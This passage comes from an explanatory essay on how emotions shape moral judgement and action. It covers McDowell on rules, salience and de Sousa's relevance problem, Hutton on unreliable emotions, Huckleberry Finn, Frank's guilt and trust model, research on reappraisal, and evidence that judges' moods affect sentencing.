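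McDowell thinks that if people tried to write down everything they believed about how to live, applying their rules mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to them, however subtle the rules were and even if they hadn't changed their minds. A vaguer rule, such as "never cause needless suffering", might have no exceptions, but only because whoever applies it still has to do the hard part, which is deciding what suffering is needless.

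McDowell argues that people who judge new cases consistently need not be following a rule, even one they can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted both the teacher's rule and his own. McDowell thinks other pupils agree on how to continue because people share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not because a rule operates mechanically inside them. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it too. Children learn what kindness is from a few examples and some talk about them, and then recognise it in cases nobody has shown them.

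This is a strong argument against a complete written code, but it doesn't show that the sensitivity is emotional, and McDowell doesn't claim in the article that it is. Hutton (2023) points out in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that McDowell, in other work, attributes people's ability to spot values to the training of their feelings.

McDowell explains how the sensitivity works when several facts bear on a decision. Someone is about to leave for a party they would enjoy and learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. No fixed ranking of pleasure and friendship gives the right answer every time, so what the person does depends on which fact is salient, meaning that it stands out as the one to act on. McDowell adds that in a fully virtuous person the salient fact "silences" the others. Such a person doesn't weigh the party against the friend's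 need, because the pleasure of the party no longer seems to be a reason to go.

*Virtuous Construal*, a defence of McDowell, argues that silencing does not require people to be detached or unfeeling, although it sounds almost inhuman. The paper interprets salience as a matter of how people construe the situation. The argument about emotion does not depend on silencing, only on the more modest claim that good judges see the right facts as important.

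### The problem of relevance

A reasoner cannot consider every fact about a situation. The governor could ask whether the prisoner's shoe size matters, or the day of the week, or the colour of the folder. Ruling out every irrelevant fact by reasoning would take too long. AI researchers met a version of this difficulty, called the frame problem, when they tried to make robots ignore facts that were irrelevant to a task.

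The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions solve the problem of what to notice by limiting what people attend to, which questions they ask and which inferences they are inclined to draw. A jealous husband notices that his wife has turned her phone face down, wonders who has been calling and finds innocent explanations hard to believe, so his jealousy can also mislead him. Martha Nussbaum writes in *Compassion* that a child's emotions "mark off patterns of salience and urgency" in its surroundings, but she also sees a darker side in the child's envy and disgust.

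De Sousa is right that something must limit attention, but other things besides emotion can do it. Elliot spent whole afternoons unable to decide how to do his filing, which seems to support de Sousa. But he also made a sensible estimate of the number of giraffes in New York City, which meant picking a few useful facts out of everything he knew. People must therefore have other ways to find what is relevant, at least when someone has set them a clear question. Training is one of them. A radiologist looks straight at the shadow on a scan without needing to feel fear.

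### The argument from salience

In *Emotion and Virtue* (2020), Sreenivasan argues that people who are models of a virtue such as compassion reliably judge what it requires, and that they could not do so without a tendency to feel sympathy. Rosat (2020), in *Étude de l'Integral view de G. Sreenivasan*, explains that without sympathy, a person isn't disposed to see that someone needs help. Ordinary sympathy needs moral correction, since people feel more of it for a friend than for a rude stranger. Sreenivasan says that cleverness and some additional moral knowledge are also required. He argues against what he calls "black box" theories, which give emotion only a marginal role in virtue.

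Sreenivasan applies the same idea to courage, where the corrected emotion is fear. As Barney (2023) describes it in *Gopal Sreenivasan, Emotion and Virtue*, people learn from properly adjusted fear how dangerous an action is, and can then decide whether it is worth the risk. Barney finds this puzzling in the case of experts, because a calm bomb-disposal officer may feel less fear than a bystander but know far more about the danger. She notes that Plato treated fear as a reaction to information, not as a source of it. A defender of Sreenivasan could reply that the officer needed fear to learn the job, but then emotion would be necessary only for acquiring the skill, not for using it.

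Barney does not dispute the neuroscientific claim behind the argument, that people can't make decisions at all without emotion to direct their attention. The studies of patients don't support such a strong claim, because most people whose emotions are blunted in adulthood still judge most cases as others do.

Rossi (2025) raises two other difficulties in *'Emotions' in Gopal Sreenivasan's Emotion and Virtue*. Sreenivasan wants to stay neutral about what emotions are, but Rossi argues that Sreenivasan's conclusion depends on what they are. Pity can alert the governor to the nurse's note if it is itself a way of registering that someone is suffering, but not if it is a response to suffering the governor has already registered. Rossi also denies that corrected emotion, cleverness and moral knowledge are together enough to explain why someone judges reliably. If he is right, even a governor with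 all three could misjudge what compassion requires. Julia Driver argues in *Comments on Emotion and Virtue by Gopal Sreenivasan* (2024) that Sreenivasan's account of compassion lacks most of the advantages he claims for it over rival theories.

In *Attending With Feeling*, Vazard denies that emotions have the function of tracking what is most important. In her view, a thought gives someone a reason to feel something only if that person is already sensitive to it. She thinks people who attend to the wrong things should work on the long-term sensibilities that make them more alert to some aspects of a situation than others.

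Even Hutton, who gives emotion a central role, accepts that something must scan the surroundings before an emotion can begin. In his account, the emotion then holds a person's attention on its object while they take in more about it. Someone may start to get angry at a remark, then notice the speaker's wry smile and calm down. Someone else's vague unease about a wildfire may deepen into sorrow as they grasp how many people and animals have suffered. This is a more plausible role for emotion than finding the relevant facts from scratch. The governor may notice the nurse's note for some other reason, but pity could make the governor think about it instead of turning the page.

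Emotion that holds attention is useful only if it holds it on the right thing. Chappell (2019), in *Overriding virtue*, defends people who let an abstract concern for the greater good override their sympathy for those whose needs are smaller but more vivid. He considers this a virtue in imperfect people, though many would call it callous. The correction that Sreenivasan requires may therefore have to come partly from general principles, not only from more feeling.

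### Are emotions perceptions of value?

Emotion might do more than direct attention. According to the perceptual theory of emotion, which Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet defend, emotions present things as good or bad much as sight presents them as red or round. Fear of a dog, for example, presents it as dangerous. People can't decide what to fear any more than they can decide what to see. Both fear and sight can mislead, and both can resist correction. A visitor may stay frightened on a glass floor that she knows is safe, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

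If the theory is right, pity can justify the belief that a prisoner's suffering matters, just as seeing a cup justifies the belief that it is there. The governor would not need an argument for the belief if there were no good reason to doubt it.

Michael Brady objected in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that an emotion prompts people to look for reasons for a belief but doesn't provide them. Seeing a cup is normally enough to establish that it is there, but someone who hears a noise at night and feels afraid still wants to know whether there is anything to fear, and listens for footsteps. Hearing footsteps would justify the belief in danger, while the fear alone would not. Brady still thinks that emotions are valuable, because they keep people looking for reasons.

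His objection weakens the perceptual theory but fits the claim about attention rather well. It is also less convincing when a feeling rests on long experience, as when Railton's lawyer feels uneasy about the jury.

Pál-Wallin (2025) makes a more radical criticism in *Affective Engagement*, denying that emotions represent their objects at all. He thinks they express what a person cares about, so whether an emotion is fitting depends on that person's whole outlook. Pity would then reveal more about the governor than about the prisoner, though it could still make the governor read the file more carefully.

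### What attention alone leaves out

The philosophers Jonna Vance and Preston Werner have tried to explain moral perception without appealing to emotion. They argue that most people's attention tends to go to features that matter morally. One passenger on an underground train notices that a woman is uncomfortable, while another hardly registers her. They think such differences in attention explain why good people notice more, make fewer mistakes about things like suffering, and recognise a situation as a moral one.

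Hutton accepts all of this but thinks two things remain unexplained. The first is how people get from the facts to a moral judgement. People can notice that someone is wincing in pain without noticing that anyone has done wrong, and no list of non-moral facts yields a moral conclusion by logic alone. The second is how people notice what matters when it isn't visible or audible. Attention to sights and sounds may miss it, as when a coded racist remark sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know its history. Emotional responses, by contrast, can draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge.

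An experience can also overturn a moral belief. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy thought that capital punishment could be justified if it helped society to progress. Then he watched an execution by guillotine in Paris and heard the severed heads thump into the box. He concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, so Hutton doubts that closer attention to the facts could explain the change. Hutton thinks Tolstoy felt horror, formed the belief that the execution was wrong, and then gave up his old belief because it conflicted with the new one.

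This is a natural reading of Tolstoy's story but not the only one. He may already have believed that killing a helpless person is wrong, and the sight may have made him apply that belief to executions for the first time. In that case emotion might have made an old belief harder to ignore without producing a new one. Horror alone is also poor evidence that an act is wrong, since many people would feel it watching open-heart surgery.

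### Can unreliable emotions give knowledge?

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, calls an emotion fitting if its object has the moral property that goes with it. Indignation, for example, fits only a wrong act. But people raised in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men kiss, which is not wrong, and a hangover or an irritating noise can make anyone indignant at an innocent remark. If people believed everything their emotions suggested, they would believe many false things.

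Hutton responds that people can learn when to distrust their emotions. Someone with bad night vision can still form reliable beliefs by trusting her eyes only in daylight. Similarly, people can suspend judgement when they feel embarrassed about their own indignation, or when they feel indignant and doubtful at once. Hutton imagines a woman, Amina, with 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting. She is embarrassed or otherwise uncomfortable about 200 of the 1,000, and 160 of those 200 are unfitting. She also feels doubt about some of the unfitting emotions that don't make her uncomfortable.

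| When Amina suspends judgement | Fitting emotions she trusts | Unfitting emotions she trusts | Share of her beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| When embarrassed | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| When embarrassed or doubtful | 752 | 8 | 98.9% |

She also ignores 48 fitting emotions, which is a small loss. Hutton lists other warning signs, such as a bad mood with no apparent cause, a clash with one's existing beliefs, or a friend's disapproval. If two people each had an independent 95% chance of noticing a warning sign about an unfitting emotion, at least one of them would notice it 99.75% of the time.

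The arithmetic is correct, but the figures are invented and favourable to Amina. Her embarrassment is a very good detector of unfitting emotions because it accompanies 80% of them and only 5% of her fitting ones. If her 200 moments of embarrassment were split evenly between fitting and unfitting emotions, suspending judgement would raise her reliability from 80% to only 87.5%.

The warning signs are also likely to fail together. People who grew up among homophobes may feel no embarrassment or doubt about their indignation, and their friends may be just as indignant. Hutton admits that his method can't help people whose emotions are badly distorted or who grew up with a thoroughly bad moral ideology. He has shown that unreliable emotions can be a source of moral knowledge, but it is an empirical question how many people have emotions that meet his conditions.

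### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1885), a white boy travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, so his conscience torments him and he sets off to report Jim. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak. Later he writes to tell Jim's owner, Miss Watson, where Jim is. Then he remembers how Jim has looked after him, says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell," and tears up the letter.

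Huck's feelings lead him to do the right thing when his stated principles require something terrible. Hutton treats Huck's sympathy for Jim as a recalcitrant emotion, one that persists despite conflicting with a person's beliefs. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for what he does because his time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person, even though his official beliefs don't yet reflect this. On this reading, Huck's sympathy responds to the fact that matters most, that Jim is a person, which his principles leave out.

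Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim might have been right by luck. He would have felt the same about a charming murderer who had been good to him, and might have felt nothing for a slave he had never met. Jonathan Bennett, who made the case famous among philosophers in 1974, thought that people should test their principles against their sympathies, but not always follow their sympathies. A parent who holds a screaming child still while a doctor cleans a wound is right to resist the urge to stop.

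The case is also a problem for Hutton's warning signs. Huck's sympathy clashes with his moral beliefs, he is ashamed of it, and most people he knows would condemn it. By Hutton's method, he should suspend judgement about whether Jim deserves his help. Tolstoy should suspend judgement too, because his horror conflicted with his theory of progress. Warning signs that protect people with mostly sound beliefs can prevent people with bad ones from learning better. Following Brady's idea, Huck could instead treat the conflict as a reason to ask what his sympathy is responding to, and whether he can answer it from his principles.

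Huck goes on believing that he has done wrong, so his sympathy changes his conduct without correcting his stated judgement. Because he is a fictional character whom Twain created to make a point, his story shows that emotion can be a better guide than stated belief, but it can't show how often this happens.

### The rationalist reply

A rationalist can explain Huck's behaviour without treating emotion as the source of his judgement. Jim has called Huck his best friend and praised him for keeping his promises, and Huck surely believes that people shouldn't betray their friends. He may have inferred, without being aware of it, that he shouldn't betray Jim. May, who counts unconscious inference as reasoning, holds that emotion mostly supports reasoning. It may draw people's attention to a fact or keep them thinking about it, but their judgement comes from what they infer. Emotion would then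 play much the same part in ethics as worry does in accountancy when it makes someone recheck a sum.

Kauppinen answers that May relies too heavily on the weak effects of incidental disgust, which provide little evidence about integral emotions. Charlie Kurth, in *What Sentimentalists Should Say about Emotion* (2019), argues that emotions involve several levels of processing and can carry morally relevant information. If so, emotions can shape a moral judgement as well as prompt people to make one.

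Kauppinen is right about the disgust experiments. Kurth's reply leaves the two sides closer than they may seem, because May could accept that people process this information and simply call the processing unconscious reasoning. The disagreement is still real if someone can lose the feeling but keep the appraisal. Patients with vmPFC damage judge attempted murder leniently, which suggests that their appraisal suffers too. Researchers could test whether these patients also notice less by giving them something like the prisoner's 200-page file and counting how many mention the nurse's note.

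### Does anyone have to feel anything?

It is unclear whether these arguments require felt emotion or only something that brings the right facts to a judge's notice. A smoke alarm draws attention to smoke without feeling fear, but it detects only one thing, whereas a good judge has to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

Any filter that lets the right facts through would solve de Sousa's problem, whether or not it involves feeling. McDowell's argument rules out a filter made of written rules, but not a sensitivity learned from examples. His argument does give a reason for caution. If people agree about new cases partly because they share human feelings, a judge without those feelings might agree with them about every familiar case and then judge new ones differently, like the pupil who continued the series as expected only up to 1,000. Whether a machine could learn to avoid this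 is a separate question.

For Sreenivasan, whether sympathy has to be felt depends on the theory of emotion, and he tries to avoid choosing one. If sympathy is essentially an evaluation, an unfelt evaluation might work as well. Feeling matters most under the perceptual theory, at least in versions where the experience itself justifies the belief. Hutton also writes about emotional experience, but his calculation does not depend on it. Any detector that was right 80% of the time and came with equally good warning signs would produce the same figures.

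A hospice nurse with 20 years' experience may be the first to notice that a patient is frightened, yet not feel upset herself. Perhaps she could learn to notice fear only because other people's fear once upset her. That would make feeling part of her training, but it would not settle whether she still needs it.

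## How do emotions help people act on their moral judgements?

A governor who has read the nurse's note and decided that the prisoner shouldn't die among strangers still has to pick up the phone. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, think emotion rarely causes action directly. Most people would say it does, as when fear makes people run and anger makes them fight. But people often feel angry or afraid and don't act, the same emotion can lead to many different actions, and joy doesn't lead to any action in particular. People also tend to regret what they do when they feel a strong emotion. If emotions mainly caused actions that people regret, natural selection would probably have weakened them.

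Full-blown emotions are also slow. Someone who waited to feel afraid before running from a tiger would be easy to catch. A bare sense that the tiger is bad takes perhaps a tenth of a second and is enough to start the person running, while conscious fear may arrive only later. Baumeister and colleagues think the fear is useful mainly for learning. The next time the survivor considers crossing the meadow where the tiger was, a twinge of unease will turn them back before they are in danger.

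### Learning from guilt

Suppose the governor leaves an application in the tray over a weekend, and the prisoner dies on the Sunday. The governor feels guilty and keeps going over what happened. Baumeister and colleagues draw on the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's theory that people often act on ready-made if-then rules, such as "if a form arrives late on Friday, leave it until Monday". Guilt prompts the governor to replace this rule with a better one. It also leaves something like one of Damasio's somatic markers, a faint guilt that returns the next time the governor is about to drop a form in the tray.

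People also learn to predict how they will feel. Baumeister and colleagues think this anticipated emotion influences behaviour more than the emotions people have at the time. The governor can expect to feel miserable on Monday without feeling guilty on Friday. Ideally, people would expect guilt to be intense, so that they took care to avoid it, but get over it quickly, so that it didn't cloud their next decision. Research on how well people predict their feelings suggests that they do tend to err in this direction.

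The theory also explains why people can't stop feeling guilty just by deciding to, although they can directly control what they do and, to a large extent, what they think about. If they could stop feeling guilty at will, they would have less reason to avoid doing wrong.

Baumeister and colleagues give conscious emotion a larger role than Damasio does, because they think it makes people work out what went wrong. Their theory also doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about sweating. The main evidence for it comes from *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?*, a meta-analysis by DeWall, Baumeister and others. Only 22% of tests found that people's current emotions had a significant effect on their behaviour or judgement, compared with 87% of tests of anticipated emotion. However, researchers had rarely tested anticipated emotion, and counting significant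 results is a crude method because small studies often miss real effects. Researchers also often measure anticipated guilt by asking about hypothetical situations, as *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* points out. Someone who cares about a rule will probably follow it and expect to feel guilty about breaking it, even if the expected guilt doesn't influence their behaviour.

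In 2003 Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au tested more directly whether guilt changes what people do next. In one experiment, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Players who had been selfish cooperated more after writing about a time they had felt guilty. In the other experiment, people played the ultimatum game twice, a week apart. Among those who made a selfish offer the first time, the people who felt guilty about it were more generous the second time than those who didn't.

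The second experiment fits the feedback theory well, because the guilt was about the offer itself and its effect lasted a week. But the people who felt guilty may have cared more about fairness to begin with. The first experiment avoids this problem, since the researchers decided who would write about guilt. However, the players learned nothing about the game from recalling an old memory, so this result looks more like a current emotion influencing behaviour directly, which Baumeister and colleagues consider unusual.

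Guilty people may cooperate in order to feel better. Gloria Manucia and two colleagues tested this kind of explanation in a 1984 experiment. They made people sad and gave some of them a placebo, which they said would keep their mood from changing for a while. Sad people usually volunteered more help than others, but not if they thought helping couldn't cheer them up.

People who do good to escape a bad feeling may look for an easier way to escape it. A governor who dreads feeling guilty can deal with each application promptly, or avoid finding out what happened to the prisoners.

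### Guilt and shame

Guilt, shame and embarrassment are self-conscious emotions, which people feel when they measure themselves against a standard. Tangney and colleagues' *Moral emotions and moral behavior* (2007) treats them as a link between people's moral standards and their actions. In the view Tangney helped to establish, guilt is about an act and shame is about the whole person, a difference that *When style meets strategy* sums up as "I did something bad" versus "I am a bad person". People can usually do something about an act, but a bad character may seem impossible to change.

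*The Moralizing Effect* associates guilt with making amends and shame with avoidance. A governor who has lost an application and feels guilty will ring headquarters and ask for a new form, but one who feels ashamed may be unable to face anyone and may hide the evidence.

In a study of 476 jail inmates published in 2014, Tangney and two colleagues found that inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Inmates more prone to shame were more likely to blame other people for what they had done, and those who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. Apart from this, shame seemed to discourage reoffending.

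Many psychologists have concluded that people should cultivate guilt and fight shame. Montes Sánchez (2014), in *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, argues that this is too simple and that guilt and shame are much harder to separate than the research assumes. Much of that research uses Tangney's Test of Self-Conscious Affect, a questionnaire that describes everyday mishaps, such as forgetting to meet a friend for lunch, and asks people how likely they would be to react in various ways. The test may also favour guilt, because some of its guilty answers include wanting to make it up to the friend. This would help explain why people who choose those answers behave well.

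She also objects that these psychologists use "moral" to mean "prosocial", or helpful to other people. A prison officer might report colleagues for beating a prisoner, then feel guilty about letting them down and withdraw the report. His guilt would lead him to repair his relationship with them, but he should not withdraw the report.

Guilt can only enforce the standards a person already has. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, and if the feedback theory is right, he should learn from that guilt to turn in the next runaway he meets. Some people also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, and excessive guilt is a symptom of depression and several other psychiatric conditions.

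### Missing one's own mistakes

People have to notice a mistake to feel embarrassed about it. In 2003 the psychologist Jennifer Beer and colleagues reported on patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which is on the underside of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the vmPFC. The patients teased strangers in ways better suited to close friends, and some were proud of this rather than embarrassed. If emotion works as feedback, pride would encourage them to do it again.

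*Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior* (Beer, John and colleagues, 2006) looked for the cause by testing four patients with orbitofrontal damage, four with frontal-lobe damage further to the side, and eight healthy people. A stranger asked each person nine questions, such as when they had last cried in front of someone, and told them they could skip any. Three judges, who didn't know that anyone had brain damage, then read transcripts and rated how appropriate the answers were.

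The orbitofrontal patients told a stranger too much about themselves in conversation. They knew as well as anyone how little people usually tell a stranger, but they thought they had behaved more appropriately than they had. When they watched a video of the conversation, their embarrassment rose more than the other groups' did. Changes in amusement, fear, anger and disgust did not differ between the groups.

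These patients could still feel embarrassed, but they seemed unable to compare their behaviour with the rule while they were talking. If so, knowing a rule and being able to feel embarrassed are not enough for self-regulation, because a person also has to keep track of what they are doing. Beer and colleagues suggest that video training might help such patients.

Four patients are too few for a firm conclusion. All four had head injuries, while the other patients had suffered strokes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The four may also have been embarrassed just to see themselves on screen, though the other groups watched themselves too and reacted less. Beer and colleagues didn't ask whether the four now realised they had said too much.

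### Promises that people can believe

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a tendency to feel guilt can benefit people before they do anything wrong, because it makes others willing to trust them. Suppose Ravi promises to help Ann with her harvest next week if she helps with his today. If she helps and he keeps his promise, each gains 3. If she helps and he breaks it, he gains 5 and she loses 2. If she refuses, neither gains anything.

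A man who cared only about his own gain would break his promise, because breaking it is worth 5 to him and keeping it is worth 3. Ann can see this, so she refuses, and he gets nothing. But if breaking a promise makes Ravi feel guilty, and the guilt reduces the value of breaking it by g, then breaking it is worth only 5 − g to him. Keeping it is better for him if 3 > 5 − g, that is, if g > 2.

| Cost of guilt to Ravi | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it | What Ann does if she knows this | What Ravi ends up with |
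|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Refuses | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Refuses | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Helps | 3 |

In the last row, Ravi never feels guilty, because he keeps his promise. He gets 3 because the prospect of guilt stops him from taking 5, so Ann can trust him. It also matters that people can't switch guilt off, because if Ravi could do so after Ann had helped him, she would have no reason to trust him.

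Ann doesn't have to be certain that Ravi would keep his word. If p is the probability that he would feel guilty enough to keep it, her expected gain from helping is 3p − 2(1 − p), which is more than zero if p is above 0.4. But she needs some way to judge how likely he is to feel guilty, since a cheat would pretend. Frank thought that emotions provide clues that are hard to fake, such as blushing or a change in the voice.

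In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can pick up on such clues. Strangers talked for up to half an hour, played a prisoner's dilemma in private and predicted what their partners would do. About 74% of players cooperated overall, compared with 81% of those whose partners expected them to cooperate. Of those expected to cheat, 57% cheated, about twice the overall rate. People can spot some cheats after a short conversation, though they were wrong about nearly half of the people they distrusted. The experiment doesn't show that they were detecting guilt rather than something else, such as general friendliness.

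Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* describes more elaborate models of how guilt could have evolved. These models support the claim that guilt can benefit the individual who feels it if certain conditions hold. In Frank's theory, one condition is that cheats can't imitate guilt too easily. His theory doesn't require anyone to feel the penalty that guilt imposes. Some engineers have tried to program a kind of guilt into robots.

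Frank applied the same reasoning to anger. People avoid provoking someone who they know will take revenge whatever the consequences. Both emotions hold people to a course of action that they might later prefer to abandon, whether or not it is a good one. For example, a hired killer who feels terrible about breaking promises is more likely to go through with the killing.

### Calming down to judge better

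People also change their emotions to judge or behave better. One method is reappraisal, thinking about a situation differently so that it causes a different or weaker feeling. Someone whose partner has cheated in a game might tell herself "it's just a game" or "maybe she made a mistake" (examples from *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Another is suppression, in which people have the feeling but don't show it.

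Feinberg and colleagues' *Liberating Reason From the Passions* (2012) reports three studies in which people judged stories designed to disgust them. In the first, people who tended to use reappraisal in daily life made fewer judgements that the researchers classed as intuitive. In the second, people described how they had reached their verdicts, and those who used reappraisal deliberated for longer. In the third, an experiment, some people watched an emotional film while reappraising their reactions to it, and others simply watched. Those who reappraised then reacted less strongly to the moral dilemmas and made fewer intuitive judgements. The researchers conclude that people are "both slave and master" of their emotional judgements, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?*

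The experiment gives good reason to think that reappraisal can change moral verdicts, because the researchers assigned some people to use it. It is less clear that the new verdicts were more reasoned. The researchers counted condemnation as "intuitive", but someone can condemn an act like Julie and Mark's incest after thinking carefully about the risks. The longer deliberation in the second study is better evidence of reasoning, but the researchers didn't assign people to use reappraisal in that study.

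Li, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Habitual Cognitive Reappraisal Was Negatively Related to Perceived Immorality*, asked 206 Chinese students to judge 15 short scenes of wrongdoing. Students who used reappraisal more often judged acts of harm (r = −0.34), unfairness (−0.25) and disloyalty (−0.15) less harshly. Reappraisal therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in judgements about harm, and less for the other two. It was not reliably related to judgements about disrespect for authority or disgusting acts, and suppression was unrelated to any of the judgements.

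The students who used reappraisal found the harmful acts slightly less unpleasant, but this explained less than a tenth of the link between reappraisal and milder verdicts. Reappraisal may work mostly in some other way, a five-point scale may be too crude to capture what the students felt, or easy-going people may both reappraise more and condemn less.

Earlier studies also disagree about which method of regulating emotion affects moral choices. Szekely and Miu found that people who habitually used reappraisal were more likely to agree to sacrifice someone in moral dilemmas, partly because the dilemmas aroused them less. Lee and Gino found that reappraisal had no effect, but that suppression made people more willing to sacrifice someone. Li and colleagues point out that the two teams used different dilemmas and that nobody had checked how well either set worked.

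Even if reappraisal reliably makes verdicts milder, a milder verdict is not always better. One scene in Li and colleagues' study showed a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin to make it entertain visitors. People who calm themselves after seeing this may simply care less about the dolphin. Reappraisal doesn't help people decide which feelings to weaken, and it seems most useful against emotions they already have reason to distrust, such as disgust at a harmless act. In an experiment described in *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes*, people who reappraised disgusting material felt roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation less disgust than a control group.

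Calm can also make people less likely to act. People whom Grecucci and colleagues taught to use reappraisal rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. They earned more money as a result, but if everyone accepted unfair offers, proposers would have less reason to be fair. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that among people who had voted for Hillary Clinton, those who used reappraisal to feel better about her defeat were less inclined to take political action. Whether this is a loss depends on the action, since calm might also keep someone from joining a riot.

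Calm helps people carry out a plan, whether the plan is good or bad. For example, a swindler who steadies his nerves before meeting a victim has regulated his emotions well. Researchers studying states that resemble calm and desperation in language models have asked whether such states can also affect which plan a system chooses.

### Changing emotions to improve people

Philosophers disagree about whether changing people's emotions can make them morally better, a practice they call affective moral enhancement. In 2008 Thomas Douglas argued that it could be acceptable to weaken emotions, such as a strong aversion to people of another race, that interfere with good motives. John Harris replied that to become morally better, a person has to understand why an act is wrong and remain free to do it anyway.

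Drugs can already change moral judgements. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy people citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the level of serotonin in the brain. The drug made them more likely to condemn harming one person to save several in emotional cases, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. It gave them no new information about these cases, so it is hard to see how it could have improved their understanding, even if their new judgements were correct.

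Huang (2025), in *I Feel I Need to Think about It*, accepts for the sake of argument that genuine moral improvement must engage a person's reason. She thinks some affective enhancement can still meet this condition, because some emotions can give people moral knowledge they might not get otherwise. Moods are different because they aren't about anything in particular. She concludes that the critics' worries apply only to attempts to improve people by altering their moods directly.

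For example, a prison service might take new governors to a hospice to talk to dying patients. The visit could teach them something about dying, and their pity would be about something real, so they could ask themselves whether it was justified. If the service instead gave them a pill that made them gentler all day, they would be gentler with everyone from dying prisoners to men planning an escape, without learning anything about dying from the pill.

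Huang's distinction helps to explain why the visit seems more respectful, but it doesn't settle which interventions are good. Propaganda films also arouse emotions about particular people, but viewers who come to hate those people have not gained moral knowledge, because an emotion must also fit its object. Her argument also depends on the disputed idea that emotions can justify beliefs. If Brady is right that emotions only prompt people to look for reasons, the hospice visit could still be worthwhile, provided the governors then looked for them.

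Changing someone's mood may also help indirectly. A severely depressed governor might read the nurse's note and feel nothing. Treatment might let the governor feel pity for the prisoner again, even though it would teach the governor nothing about him.

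## Would a decision-maker without emotion be fairer?

Suppose two prisoners with the same illness and the same prognosis apply for early release in the same month. One prison's governor has just come back from a funeral and hurries the papers to headquarters. The other's has just had a row with a colleague and leaves them in the tray. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, but here the outcome depends on the governors' moods. A program without feelings would presumably treat both applications the same. This is the simplest argument for taking emotion out of official decisions, and some evidence from real courts supports it.

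### Sentencing after a football defeat

Experiments found that unrelated disgust barely changes moral verdicts, but anger and disappointment may affect how severely judges punish. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied juvenile courts in Louisiana, where Louisiana State University (LSU) football has an enormous following. Their data covered 9,234 first-time offenders aged 10 to 17, sentenced by 209 judges during the football seasons from 1996 to 2012. About 27% were placed in custody and the rest on probation. Judges set the length of each sentence without mandatory guidelines.

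Defeats hurt most when fans expect to win, so Eren and Mocan used betting odds to find the games that LSU was favoured to win by at least four points. LSU lost 14 of these. In the working week after such a defeat, sentences were about 32 days longer than after an expected win, or 6% of the 514-day average. The effect had gone by the second week. Neither defeats in evenly matched games nor surprise wins had a clear effect.

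Judges who had taken their first degree at LSU added about 72 days to sentences after an unexpected LSU defeat. Other judges added 11 days, which could be due to chance. Unexpected results for other prominent college teams made no difference. Because the courts assigned cases to judges at random, any bad mood among lawyers or defendants would not easily explain why the judge's old university mattered.

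Black defendants seem to have received most of the extra time. Their sentences rose by about 43 days, compared with 5 for white defendants, although the evidence for this difference is weaker than that for the overall effect. In ordinary weeks, Black and white defendants with similar cases received similar sentences. If the difference is real, a bad mood brought out a bias that otherwise didn't show in sentencing.

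Fourteen defeats is a small sample, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 days. The defeats also didn't affect who went into custody. Still, this evidence is more reliable than the better-known finding that judges grant parole more often after a meal break. Critics of that study question whether the cases were heard in random order.

### A child on a waiting list

Emotion can also cause unfairness when the case itself provokes it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom defines empathy as feeling what another person seems to feel, and argues that people feel it more easily for someone who is nearby, similar to them or identifiable than for strangers they know only as a number. If a vaccine makes one little girl seriously ill, people can empathise with her and her parents, but not with a dozen other children who would die if the vaccinations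 stopped, because nobody knows who they would be.

Bloom cites an experiment published in 1995 by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, supposedly a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make the rest of her life more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of the students asked to listen objectively, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those asked to imagine how she felt. In a companion experiment, people whom empathy had led to favour someone still agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair.

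Bloom wants people to act on compassion, guided by reasoning. By compassion he means caring how others fare without sharing their pain. His argument therefore gives more reason to avoid relying on shared pain than to prefer a decision-maker with no emotion at all.

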